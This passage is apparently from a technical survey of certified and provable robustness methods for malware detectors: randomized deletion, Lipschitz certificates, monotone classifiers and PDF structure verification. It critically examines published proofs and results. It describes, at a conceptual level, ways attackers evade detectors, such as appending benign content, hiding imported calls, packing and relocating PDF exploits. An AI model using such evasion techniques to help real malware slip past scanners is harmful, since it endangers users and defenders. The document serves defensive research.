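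The same proof applies because it works for sequences of any kind of element. At 99.5% deletion, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 chunks, both almost identical to the byte-level results. At that radius, the certificate covers replacing 137 instructions with others of any length, which could change several hundred bytes. Computing the certificate took about twice as long as at the byte level.

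Disassemblers make mistakes, though, and Huang and colleagues do not discuss how these affect the certificate. Under the theorem, the verdict holds if the chunk sequences that Ghidra produces for the original and altered files differ by no more than the radius, even if Ghidra misread both files. But an attacker who changes a single instruction may change far more than one chunk in Ghidra's output.

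On ordinary PCs, instructions differ in length and nothing marks where one ends. For example, the three bytes 131, 236 and 92 form an instruction that subtracts a small number from a register. If an attacker changes 131 to 129, the processor reads a longer number, so the instruction grows to six bytes by taking in the next three, and the following instructions may start in different places. The old boundaries usually return after a few instructions. But Ghidra also identifies which parts of a file are code, partly by following the program's jumps. If an attacker hides a jump so that Ghidra treats a 3,000-byte function as data, about a thousand instruction chunks become 3,000 single bytes, a change far beyond any radius in these experiments.

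A chunk-level certificate doesn't guarantee safety against even one changed byte unless the defender can show how far that change can spread through the disassembly. A defender can run the disassembler on a known variant and count the differences, but that doesn't help with variants nobody has seen.

Random deletion might work better on records of a program's behaviour than on its bytes. A program can't run with most of its bytes deleted, but a detector could run the whole program, record its API calls and then delete entries from the record. Huang and colleagues suggest this as future work. The certificate would be measured in inserted, deleted or replaced calls and would not require a disassembler.

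### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate leaves far fewer bytes in short files than in long ones. At 99.5%, a copy of a 20 KB program has about 100 bytes left and a copy of a 2 MB program has about 10,000. The short program may have too little left to classify, while a higher rate could give the long one a larger certified radius.

*AdaptDel* lets the rate rise with length. For an input of length n, its main version deletes each element with probability

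max(p₀, 1 − k/n),

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k a fixed number. Above the minimum, a copy keeps about k elements however long the input is. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts inputs into groups by length and searches for the best k in each group.

The certificate is harder to prove, because an attacker who inserts or deletes something also changes the deletion rate. The probabilities of a copy of x and its counterpart from x′ then differ by a factor that depends on how many elements the copy keeps, rather than being constant. The proof therefore assumes the worst case, in which all malicious votes fall on the copies that become rarest after the attack. To find the radius, the method tries r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, checks every split of r into insertions, deletions and substitutions, and stops when one of those splits could change the verdict.

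On four text-classification tasks, *AdaptDel* increased the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with *CERT-ED*, which uses a fixed deletion rate, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. *AdaptDel* also reports that the median number of texts in the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Five extra edits can account for this whole increase. The language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, so each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by a million or more.

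*AdaptDel* has no experiments on malware and mentions malware detection only as a task on which the fixed rate had worked. If an adaptive rate kept 1,250 bytes in each copy of a 2 MB program, as the fixed rate does for a 250 KB program, the largest possible radius would rise from 138 bytes to roughly 1,160. It is unknown whether a detector could still recognise the program from so few bytes.

The length rule could also help attackers who go beyond the radius. If an attacker appends 1 MB to a 250 KB program, the fixed rate still leaves about 1,250 of the program's own bytes in each copy, whereas a constant total of 1,250 bytes would leave only about 250.

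### Certificates without sampling

Random deletion needs thousands of copies of each file, and its certificates hold only with high probability. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that avoids both drawbacks for one type of text classifier. Levenshtein distance is the usual name for edit distance that counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), presents LipsLev as a way to extend Lipschitz-based certificates to text.

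The method limits how much one edit can change the margin, which is the difference between the scores of the top class and any other. This limit, G, is called a Lipschitz constant. If the margin is g, the verdict does not change under up to ⌊g/G⌋ edits. For example, with a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, the certified radius is two edits. The classifier runs once, and the certificate is exact.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues find G by bounding the effect of each layer and multiplying the bounds. They measure changes to a sequence of vectors with a version of edit distance in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length, and substituting one vector for another adds the distance between them. The first layer turns characters into vectors, so one edit can change the result by at most the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater. The next layer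 slides a filter along the text one character at a time. A filter ten characters wide covers any given character in ten positions, so the layer's bound adds up the effects at all ten.

With ordinary training, G is so large that no text gets a certificate. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by its bound during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, this lowered accuracy from between 86% and 89% to between 63% and 67%.

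Even then, the radii are tiny. On the news dataset AG-News, the most accurate version classified 74.8% of texts correctly and certified 38.8% against one edit and 13.93% against two. The best result, 75.33% at two edits, came from a test on only 50 long news articles. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that longer texts are easier to certify. The calculation took less than a fiftieth of a second per text, about 900 to 140,000 times faster than trying every possible single edit. *AdaptDel* nevertheless judges the method's accuracy and guarantees much weaker than those of random deletion.

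The design of existing detectors is the obstacle to using this method on files of several megabytes. Running time alone would not prevent it, because one pass through such a network takes time proportional to the length of the input. MalConv's filters move 500 bytes at a time, so one byte inserted near the front changes the content of every later block. Any bound on the effect of that edit therefore grows with the length of the file, which leaves no useful G. A network whose filters moved one byte at a time would avoid this but would have to evaluate about two million positions instead of 4,200. With G equal to 1, it would also need a margin of at least 128 to match a radius of 128 bytes, and in the published experiments even a margin of 2 is hard to reach on most texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only text and name scaling to larger models as an open problem, so random deletion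 remains the only one of these methods with measured results on whole programs.

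## Detectors whose malice score can only rise

An attacker can defeat both window voting and random deletion by adding enough benign content, because both methods count some content as evidence that a file is benign. A detector whose malice score never falls when content is added does not have this weakness.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built a detector of this kind for Windows programs, which they describe in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). Write x ≤ x′ if no feature is lower in the file x′ than in the file x. A detector f is monotone if

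x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If an attacker can only raise features or leave them unchanged, an altered file scores at least as high as the original, so the detector still catches any malware it would have caught unaltered. This holds for any number of changes, so the certificate needs no radius. It also takes no extra computing, because every malicious verdict is automatically certified. The difficulty is finding features that attackers cannot lower.

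### Choosing features that attackers can only raise

Incer and colleagues started with about 200,000 features from an earlier detector, nearly all of them yes-or-no facts taken from VirusTotal reports. The reports include a record of what each program did in a sandbox, so the detector is not purely static. For each type of feature, they asked whether an attacker could easily switch it on, off, or both. They dropped the features that an attacker could easily switch both ways, which left about 100,000.

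| Evidence | Treatment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Imported libraries | one feature per library, however the program loads it | malware needs the libraries it uses |
| Packing | one feature for any packer | attackers who pack have a reason to |
| Digital signatures | one feature per trusted signer, on if that signature is missing | attackers can remove a signature but not obtain one |
| File, process and registry operations | kept | removing one may break the malware |
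| Header fields, section entropy, network addresses, sequences of API calls | dropped | easy to change or disrupt |

Some features became monotone only after redesign. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packer, so switching packers turned one feature off and another on. An attacker can also stop listing a library in the import table and load it while the program runs, so the redesign merged the features for the two kinds of import.

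The signature features show that a monotone detector can use evidence that a program is benign, as long as attackers cannot fake that evidence. A signer counted as trusted if it had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and had passed a manual check.

The model was an ensemble of decision trees. When a tree splits on a feature, the training software prevents the branch for the higher value from producing a lower score.

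Incer and colleagues tested the monotone detector on more than a million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware on average at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary tree ensemble with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. However, the monotone detector used fewer features as well as a restricted model, and no experiment separates the two effects.

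Both detectors caught a smaller share of malware over time. The monotone detector trained in March 2013 caught 57% at first but only 44% in June 2014, when its false positive rate had risen from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector fell from 68% to 47% over the same period, which cut its lead from 11 percentage points to 3.

A defender can also run both detectors and flag a file if either one does. One such pair caught 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector caught 56%, and an attacker cannot hide those files by adding to them. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so an attacker might still get those files through.

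The guarantee holds only if the assumptions about the features are correct. Malware that detects the sandbox and does nothing there switches off many behavioural features at once. There may also be a mistake in the features that count file operations. Incer and colleagues describe them as thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files", which further operations cannot switch off. But some names in their list of the most important features look like ranges, such as 8 to 16 files read. If the software did use ranges, a program could switch off one of these features by reading more files, and this could lower its malice score.

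### Non-negative MalConv

The simplest monotone model adds up weighted features and flags a file when the total passes a threshold. If no weight is negative, a new feature cannot lower the total. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues applied this idea to detectors that read raw bytes in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They reset any negative weight to zero after each training step.

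One of their models checks for particular six-byte sequences anywhere in a file. The ordinary version was 95.5% accurate, but appending the 41 most benign-looking sequences got every malicious file past it. The non-negative version was 91.1% accurate, and appending sequences had no effect. The argument holds in this case because appending data leaves all the existing sequences in place. But inserting a byte in the middle of the code can break up to five sequences that span that point.

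They also trained a non-negative MalConv. It was 89.4% accurate and missed 11.2% of malware, while the ordinary version was 94.1% accurate and missed 2.8%. They then added an unused section of computed bytes to 1,000 malicious files. This got 95.4% of them past the ordinary version but only 0.6% past the non-negative one.

In theory, none of the modified files should have evaded the detector. Fleshman and colleagues traced the failures to the special value MalConv uses to pad short files. The malicious training files were probably shorter on average than the benign ones, so the network had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware. Adding a section to a file replaces some of the padding and so removes some of that evidence. Random bytes in the added section worked just as well as computed ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest setting the eight numbers that represent the padding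 value to zero.

*Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) notes that other studies still got malware past non-negative MalConv by appending bytes. Overwriting bytes can also lower MalConv's score. Non-negative weights make the score rise with the eight numbers that represent each byte, but replacing one byte with another can lower all eight.

Adding whole blocks is safer, because a new block cannot lower any of the maxima that MalConv keeps. But appended bytes rarely start at a block boundary, so they usually also change the original file's last block. Insertions near the front cause the same shifting and truncation as in DRSM.

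Saha and colleagues report that non-negative MalConv, which had 88.36% accuracy in their DRSM tests, did poorly against attacks that repeatedly query the detector. They cite three earlier papers with similar findings. One of these attacks, GAMMA, does more than add content, because its new sections also change the headers and can shift existing data.

The version that Saha and colleagues tested may also have been weaker than the original. They say that only the last layer's weights were non-negative, while Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer. Saha and colleagues also describe MalConv as ending in a softmax, a layer that compares a malicious score with a benign one. Added content can then raise the benign score, and Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof that non-negative weights offer no real protection with a softmax. If the tested version kept that layer, it had no guarantee even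 against changes that only add content.

### Which layers need the constraint

In *More Is Never Less* (2026), Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro measured how much the choice of layers matters. They used Android apps, each described by a list of strings such as requested permissions and API calls. The attacker knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps, each time picking the one that lowered the score most.

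The table gives the results for five networks. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The last column gives the percentage of detected malware that the attacker then got past the detector.

| Network | F1 without attack | Evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.5 | 100 |
| Non-negative output layer only | 17.5 | 100 |
| Non-negative weights in every layer | 13.1 | 0 |
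| Maximum over features, ordinary output layer | 48.1 | 96.5 |
| Maximum over features, non-negative output layer (MalSets) | 38.4 | 0 |

Constraining only the output layer of the ordinary network fails because the first layer adds up the contributions of all features. Benign features with negative weights can cancel the malicious ones before the output layer. Constraining every layer prevents this but produces a very poor detector.

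MalSets, their own design, avoids most of that loss. A language model turns each string into numbers, and a small network converts these into 200 responses. MalSets keeps the highest value of each response across all the app's strings and combines these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a string cannot lower any maximum, so the score cannot fall and the earlier layers need no constraint. MalSets also uses strings that were not in its training data, while the other monotone detectors in the comparison ignore them. But the guarantee still lowers F1 by about ten points, and it does not cover attackers who remove or disguise features.

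Monotonicity reduces a detector's accuracy in large part because some benign programs contain every feature of a piece of malware. If malware has features A and B, and a benign program has A, B and C, a monotone detector that flags the malware must also flag the benign program. Herzog and colleagues appear to have found this problem for 32% of the malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but for only 3% when they used every string.

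The way a network combines information about a program's functions can also break monotonicity. *Mal2GCN*, by Kargarnovin and colleagues, represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another, and uses non-negative weights to protect against added code. But the basic design averages over all functions, so an attacker can lower the average by adding empty ones. To guarantee robustness against added functions, the network would have to use something like a maximum instead.

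### Ordering programs by what an attacker can do

Gimenez and colleagues give a general account that does not depend on one model or list of features. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write P ≤ P′ if some sequence of them turns program P into P′. With the feature map φ, the classifier f and the threshold τ, a detector is robust if

P ≤ P′ and f(φ(P)) ≥ τ together imply f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

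This ordering differs from the ordering of numbers because often neither of two programs can become the other. Two different programs can also sometimes each become the other, for instance when an attacker can rename a section and then restore the old name.

Their first proposition is that a monotone feature map and a monotone classifier together give a robust detector. If P ≤ P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) because the map is monotone, and f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)) because the classifier is too. So if the score of P reaches the threshold, the score of P′ does as well.

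The proposition can rule out features before training. If an attacker can turn P into P′ and back, a monotone map must give both the same features. It must therefore ignore section names if attackers can change them freely. Byte shares also fail, because appending bytes can lower them. If a 10,000-byte file contains 1,000 zeros, appending 10,000 nonzero bytes lowers the share of zeros from 10% to 5%, although the count stays at 1,000. Many of the standard EMBER features are such shares.

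Gimenez and colleagues therefore selected 40 features that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections, the number of imported functions, and signs of a removed signature or a changed DOS stub. An attacker can raise these values, but doing so never lowers a monotone classifier's malice score.

### Is every robust detector monotone?

Gimenez and colleagues also claim the converse, that every robust detector is monotone after suitable processing of its features. In their proof, they rank feature vectors by the detector's score, then argue that because the detector is robust, no permitted transformation can lower a program's rank.

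A robust detector's malice score can still fall, because robustness here requires only that the verdict stay the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a malicious program scores 0.9. If permitted changes can lower its score to 0.7 but no further, the detector is robust for this program.

Using the detector's verdict instead of its score repairs the proof. Let v(P) be 1 if the detector flags P and 0 otherwise. By the definition of robustness, no permitted transformation turns a 1 into a 0, so v is a feature that never falls. The rule "flag the program if v is 1" is monotone and gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

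The repaired result is true but has little practical use, because computing v requires a finished robust detector, which is what the defender was trying to build. The result also does not show that training can find useful features whose values never fall, or that a monotone model trained on ordinary features can match the best robust detector.

As printed, the proposition states only that the detector's score is a rising function of some processed features. This is true of any detector, however fragile, because the score itself can serve as the processed feature. Robustness also requires that the attacker cannot lower the processed features, a condition missing from the proposition.

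Herzog and colleagues cite this work as showing that a score that never falls is both sufficient and necessary for robustness. But they later correctly describe such a score as a stronger property than keeping the malicious verdict.

### Learning safe combinations of features

Choosing features by hand requires detailed knowledge of attacks. ERDALT, a method from Gimenez and colleagues, instead learns from examples of altered malware. For each example, it subtracts the original file's features from the altered file's. The resulting perturbation vector records how much the attack changed each feature.

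The first layer of ERDALT's network computes weighted sums of the features. Training penalises any sum that a recorded perturbation vector would lower. A monotone network then computes the score from these sums.

In their example, an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the count of CreateFile calls by one and raises the count of CreateFileEx calls by one. A monotone detector cannot use the CreateFile count directly, because the attacker can lower it, but it can safely use the sum of the two counts, which stays the same.

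A weighted sum of the two counts is safe if no change available to the attacker lowers it. Each attacker in the table also has all the abilities listed in the rows above.

| New ability | Change in the counts | Condition on the weights | Safe evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add either call | (+1, 0) or (0, +1) | neither is negative | both counts and their sum |
| Replace CreateFile with CreateFileEx | (−1, +1) | CreateFileEx has at least as much weight | the CreateFileEx count and the sum |
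| Hide a CreateFile call | (−1, 0) | CreateFile has zero weight | the CreateFileEx count |
| Hide a CreateFileEx call | (0, −1) | both are zero | none |

An attacker might hide a call by having the program look up the function's address while it runs. Once the attacker can do this for CreateFile, the sum can fall, so the detector can no longer rely on it. The CreateFileEx count remains safe until the attacker can hide that call too, but it doesn't help detect malware that originally used only CreateFile. Each new attacker ability adds a condition on the weights without removing any, so the set of safe combinations can only shrink.

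Packing can remove all this evidence in one step. A packed file's import table may list little more than the unpacking routine needs, so most import counts can fall to zero, as can counts of strings or instructions in the compressed code. If the threat model includes packing, all these counts must have zero weight. The guarantee for the 40 hand-picked features does not cover packing either, because those features include the number of imported functions.

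The main evidence left after packing is any feature that packing itself raises, such as the single feature for packers that Incer and colleagues use. Some legitimate programs are packed too, so this evidence alone cannot show that a program is malicious. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed programs to dynamic analysis, because a packed program still has to carry out its actions when it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* scores the logs of a running program, and each new line can only raise the score. A detector on a user's computer can therefore stop a program as soon as its score crosses the threshold, since nothing the program does later could reverse the verdict.

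In the proof for ERDALT, a sequence of transformations changes the features by the sum of its perturbation vectors. If none of these vectors lowers any of the weighted sums that the monotone network takes as input, the whole sequence cannot lower them either, so the malice score cannot fall. The proof assumes that there are finitely many perturbation vectors and that all of them are known during training, but it is enough if every change is a sum of recorded vectors, each multiplied by a non-negative number.

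EMBER features do not fit this assumption well. Appending 1,000 bytes changes the byte shares of a small file much more than those of a large one, so the same transformation gives a different vector for almost every file. The training penalty may also leave small violations, which a defender would have to check for after training. Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT only empirically robust.

They compare ERDALT with a simpler method, perturbation-vector feature selection, which drops every feature that any recorded attack lowered. In the CreateFile example, this method would drop the CreateFile count even though the sum is safe. On EMBER, it kept none of the byte features and 1.9% of the string features, while ERDALT used 84.9% of the byte features and 94.2% of the string features. But a safe combination can still be uninformative. For example, the shares of all 256 byte values add up to 1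 in every file, so no attack can lower their sum, but the sum can't help distinguish malware from harmless files.

### What the attacks showed

Gimenez and colleagues trained their models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs. They tested them on 4,611 benign programs and 55,000 malicious ones from families that were not in the training data. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

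Robustness was tested with eight attacks from the secml-malware library, each given 60 seconds, on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. In the table, robustness is the share of these files that no attack got past the detector. The feature selection and ERDALT also learned from 1,033 examples of altered malware.

| Features | Model | AUC | Robustness | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
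| 40 hand-picked | neural network | 89.9% | 100% | nothing |
| 40 hand-picked | monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | robust if attackers cannot lower the features |
| 40 hand-picked | monotone trees | 76.2% | 100% | the same |
| 40 hand-picked | random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | nothing |
| EMBER | neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | nothing |
| EMBER | trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | nothing |
| EMBER | monotone trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | nothing, because attackers can lower some features |
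| EMBER after selection | random forest | 95.2% | 100% | nothing |
| EMBER after selection | monotone trees | 86.7% | 100% | robust against the recorded changes |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% | robust against the recorded changes if the first layer never lowers a sum |

Only three of the five detectors that reached 100% have a proof. With the hand-picked features, the ordinary neural network resisted all the attacks and had a far higher AUC than the monotone one. The only reason to accept the monotone network's lower AUC would therefore be its proof, which also covers additions that nobody has tried. An attacker with more time might find a combination of raised features that the ordinary network classifies as benign.

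On the full EMBER features, 53 of the 200 files evaded the monotone trees and 50 evaded the ordinary ones. The monotonicity constraint gives no protection when attackers can lower the features, and here it also reduced the AUC by almost five points.

ERDALT stopped all but eight of the files. If the conditions of its proof had held for these attacks, none would have evaded it. Either the attacks changed features in ways the training examples did not cover, or the first layer did not fully satisfy its constraints.

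Both parts of ERDALT contributed to the result. The learned first layer alone raised the neural network's robustness from 82.0% to 91.0%, but the monotone constraint alone lowered it to 71.5%. When the researchers also trained on altered malware, a method called adversarial training, robustness reached 100% and the AUC fell to 85.5%.

Among the detectors without a proof, the random forest with selected features did best, with 100% robustness and an AUC of 95.2%. However, it can still treat a higher feature value as evidence that a file is benign. Even against the same eight attacks, its perfect score on 200 files is statistically compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%.

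AUC is also a poor guide to how these detectors would perform in use, because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones far too high for a scanner. Gimenez and colleagues do not report how much malware their monotone models catch at false positive rates of 1% or 0.1%, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 61.9% that Incer and colleagues measured.

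## Certifying over extracted features and document structure

A monotone detector needs no limit on how much an attacker adds, but it cannot rely on any feature that an attacker can lower. Other certificates allow feature values to rise or fall within a limit. These proofs apply to feature values, so the defender still has to work out how that limit relates to changes in a file.

### When a proof about features protects a file

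Suppose a certificate for the file x covers every feature vector within a distance R of φ(x), where φ is the feature map. It protects against a set of file changes only if

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ R

for every file x′ that those changes can produce. The double bars stand for whichever distance the certificate uses. A defender can check the condition one step at a time. If one change of a certain kind never moves the features by more than L, then k such changes move them by at most kL, and the certificate covers R/L changes, rounded down.

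To find L, the defender has to study the feature extractor and the file format. Measuring altered files is not enough, because it shows only the largest movement seen so far. Some changes can move a feature without limit. For example, if a feature is the file size in bytes divided by a million, an attacker can still move it by 100 by appending a hundred million bytes. A defender can cap the feature, for instance by recording every file above 10 MB as 10 MB, or use yes-or-no features, which each move by at most 1.

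L must also cover the side effects of a change. If a tool has to add a section for each new import, an L derived from import counts alone would be too small.

Feature vectors that belong to no file leave the certificate valid but make it harder to obtain. An experiment in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) suggests how common such vectors are. The researchers attacked 13 neural networks that detect malicious PDFs, changing the features directly, and on average found evasive vectors for more than 99% of the malware. For 495 of the files, they then built real PDFs by inserting or deleting the matching objects. The networks caught 35% of these PDFs, probably in part because the inserted objects brought features of their own. About 6% evaded detection and still worked as malware.

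### PDFs as trees

The same paper has the best example of features that do fit the condition. A PDF consists of objects, such as pages and scripts, that refer to one another. A PDF reader starts at a root object and follows the references. Keeping only the shortest path to each object gives a tree, with branches such as /Root/Pages and /Root/OpenAction. The OpenAction branch specifies what the PDF reader does when it opens the document, so it is a convenient place for a malicious script.

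Chen and colleagues took their features from Hidost, an earlier PDF detector. Each feature records whether a particular path exists in the document. Their training data contains 3,514 paths in 42 branches directly below the root. An attacker who rewrites a script without changing any path does not change the features. An attacker who adds material under /Root/Pages can switch on at most 1,195 features, and the defender knows which ones.

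They rejected the 202 features of another detector, PDFrate, because many of them are counts. Inserting pages raises many of these counts, and can raise the page count to the largest number the software can store.

Chen and colleagues measure the difference between two PDFs by subtree distance, the number of branches directly below the root in which they differ. Adding one page or a thousand gives a distance of 1. They use this measure because counting changed features would make an edit to the pages look about 300 times as large as an edit to the metadata, which changes at most four features. They then define robustness properties, each of which requires the detector to keep classifying a malicious PDF as malicious after any change of a certain kind, such as any addition within one branch. Additions within /Root/Pages alone can produce up to 2^1195 feature vectors.

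Many of these vectors describe broken or harmless documents. For example, deleting the OpenAction branch may remove the exploit, the part that attacks the PDF reader, but the deletion property still requires the detector to classify the document as malicious.

One weak point in the link between edits and features is that a PDF object can have several references to it. Suppose the only path to an object is a long one in one branch, and an attacker adds a reference that creates a shorter path in another branch. If the extractor records only the shortest path, the old path disappears from the features. The single insertion has then changed two branches, so a proof about additions to one branch does not cover it.

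The tree also depends on the parser, the program that reads the file's structure for the detector. PDF readers often accept files that break the format's rules, so an attacker may be able to write a file that the victim's reader and the detector's parser interpret differently. Chen and colleagues used a parser modified to handle malformed malware, and it still failed on 32 of 3,448 malicious test files.

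### Training on the worst case

To check a property for one file, the software gives each feature a range of possible values. For additions to one branch, it gives each missing path in that branch the range 0 to 1 and fixes all other features at their current values. For deletions, it gives that range to the existing paths in the branch instead. It repeats the check for each branch.

It then calculates how much the network's output can vary within these ranges. Suppose a unit in the network computes 3a − 2b + 1, where path a exists and the attacker may add path b. Its output lies between 2 and 4. Each layer passes such ranges to the next until the last layer. The file gets a certificate if the malicious score stays above the benign one throughout the final range.

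Plain ranges soon become too wide to be useful. If two units both equal b, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but range arithmetic gives −1 to 1. Chen and colleagues use symbolic interval analysis, which writes the bounds as formulas in the original features so that such terms cancel. The network's units also replace negative values with zero, which bends the graph of their output. The method encloses this bend between two straight lines. The resulting bounds can be wider than the true range but never narrower.

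Training minimises the equally weighted sum of the error on the unaltered file and the error at the worst output that the bounds allow. The second error applies only to malicious files, so the certificates are one-sided. Training a network against additions and deletions in one branch took 84 minutes, while training the ordinary network took less than one minute.

### Verified accuracy and false positives

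The table shows the percentage of malicious test PDFs that each detector provably still catches. The last row shows the percentage of benign PDFs that each detector wrongly flags. "One-branch training" covers additions and deletions in one branch, and "extended training" also covers additions anywhere.

| The attacker may | Ordinary network | Retrained on altered PDFs | Monotone trees | One-branch training | Extended training |
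|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete within one branch | 90.25 | 98.51 | 7.67 | 99.68 | 99.03 |
| add within one branch | 0 | 0 | 99.04 | 91.86 | 99.00 |
| delete within two branches | 49.82 | 87.47 | 0 | 85.28 | 58.58 |
| add anywhere | 0 | 0 | 99.04 | 0 | 88.99 |
| False positives | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.78 | 0.56 | 1.89 |

The paper's headline figure of 92.27% is the average of the first three rows for one-branch training. The figures of 99.68% and 85.28% in its conclusion are both results for deletion, although the paper gives the first as the result for insertion.

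The network with one-branch training was 99.74% accurate. It flagged 15 of the 2,698 benign test files as malware, a false positive rate of 0.56%, while the ordinary network flagged 2. That is a small increase in exchange for a proof, but the rate is still more than five times the 0.1% that many detection tasks require. Extending the guarantee to additions anywhere more than tripled the rate, to about the level of the monotone trees.

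Some of the verified percentages are probably too low. Another network, trained only against additions anywhere, had a verified accuracy of 99.21% against those additions but only 91.86% against additions within one branch. Additions within one branch are a subset of additions anywhere, so the true figure for one branch must be at least 99.21%, and the difference comes from loose bounds.

Attacks, by contrast, can underestimate how much malware could evade detection. Against the network retrained on altered PDFs, an attack restricted to one branch evaded detection for 15.4% of the malware. The same kind of attack evaded detection for only 5.3% when it was allowed to add anything anywhere, even though it could have made the same changes as the restricted attack.

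Chen and colleagues also built a detector that deletes each branch in turn and flags a PDF if a network flags any of the resulting versions. They report a score of 99.97% against additions to one branch, since deleting the altered branch removes whatever the attacker added. This argument does not quite prove the 99.97%, because it works only if the network flags the original PDF without that particular branch. The detector may have flagged the original because of a different version, one that the attacker's addition also affects.

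### The attacks that remained

The certificates do not cover an attacker who edits many branches. One automated attack of this kind mutated real PDFs at random, favoured the versions with lower malice scores and used a sandbox to check that they still worked. It eventually got all its PDFs past the network with one-branch training, but it had to change between 159 and 475 features to do so, compared with 49 to 133 for the ordinary network.

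Chen and colleagues attacked the monotone trees by moving the exploit to a different place in the document. This evaded the trees on every file, with at most ten features changed in each. They combined this attack with edits scattered over many branches to attack the network with extended training. After three weeks the network still caught 44% of the files, but the search had stalled, and they say the attack needs improvement.

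A simpler attack inserts the malicious objects into a benign document. Of 250 working PDFs made this way, the ordinary network and the one with one-branch training detected none. The monotone trees detected 48.8%, and the network with extended training detected 50.8%.

Together with the deletion results, this suggests that the network with one-branch training has learned little about exploits. It provably still flags nearly all the malicious PDFs after any one branch is deleted, which in many cases must include the branch with the exploit, yet it misses exploits inside ordinary documents. It may instead recognise how the malicious PDFs in this collection were built. All the files came from Contagio, a public malware archive, and the sandbox ran Windows XP with Acrobat Reader 8.

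### Smoothing over features

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, so researchers have also applied it to extracted features. *CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) uses it to detect malicious PDFs. Giri and colleagues describe their method as smoothing with constraints on the features. It prioritizes the features using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among them. What a radius means again depends on how far one edit moves the features. If a certificate over Hidost's paths counted changed features, it would need a radius of 4 to cover every edit to the metadata and 1,195 to cover every addition under /Root/Pages.

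Luo, Lu and colleagues warn in *Certified Robustness of Malware Deep Learning Identification Model Based on Random Smoothing* that adding noise to all features may destroy the malicious function. The noisy copies don't have to work for the certificate to hold, since nobody runs them, but they may be hard for a classifier to recognise. A defender could instead add noise only to a fixed set of features. The Gaussian formula would then be valid for changes to those features, provided all the others stay the same. This condition is hard to meet for real files, because most edits change features of several kinds.

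Giri and colleagues instead add noise to a different random tenth of the remaining EMBER features in each copy, so the Gaussian formula does not support their stated guarantee.

Even if the formula did apply, the radius would be tiny. With 50 unanimous votes, their lower bound on the vote share is about 0.83, which gives a radius just under 0.3 at a noise level of 0.3. Appending one byte changes an unscaled file-size feature by 1, more than three times that radius. They describe no rescaling, and their decision-tree model would not need it. Noise of 0.3 is also far too small to test whether the model depends on file size, since a tree that splits at 33,000 bytes gives the same answer for almost every noisy copy.

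Giri and colleagues also search for the highest noise level at which the lower bound stays above one half, and call the result the maximum certified radius. But the formula gives a radius of almost zero when the bound is just above one half, so this search can pick one of the worst noise levels. The search also chooses the noise level separately for each file. An altered file might therefore receive a different noise level from the original, and a certificate computed for one level does not cover a classifier that uses another.

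Besides scaling the features, the defender would still have to limit how far rewriting a program moves the scaled features. The paper reports that most files rewritten by its metamorphic tool had a cosine similarity above 99% with the originals. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors rather than the distance, so two vectors of length 1,000 can have a similarity of 99% and be about 141 apart.

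The unprotected model still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, so Giri and colleagues strengthened the attack by adding noise and deletions to the feature vectors extracted from those files. When 40% of the feature groups were damaged, the unprotected model caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. However, no attacker had produced files with these vectors, and the smoothed model had trained on similar damage. Its training data included damaged copies of malicious files only, so it could also have learned to treat damage as a sign of malware. The precision of about 99% in a related test with benign files suggests that this does not fully explain the result.

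They also added noise to the eight numbers that represent each byte in MalConv. If every byte gets noise, the Gaussian formula applies, but only to distances between those numbers. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, such numbers start out random, with two different bytes about 4 apart on average. Unless training brings them much closer together, a radius of 0.3 does not cover replacing a single byte.

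The accompanying attack corrupted bytes at random and did not help malware evade detection. With 40% of the bytes corrupted, the unprotected MalConv still caught all the malware, but its accuracy fell to 65.54% because it flagged benign files. On clean files, smoothing increased the share of missed malware from 0.7% to 2.9%.

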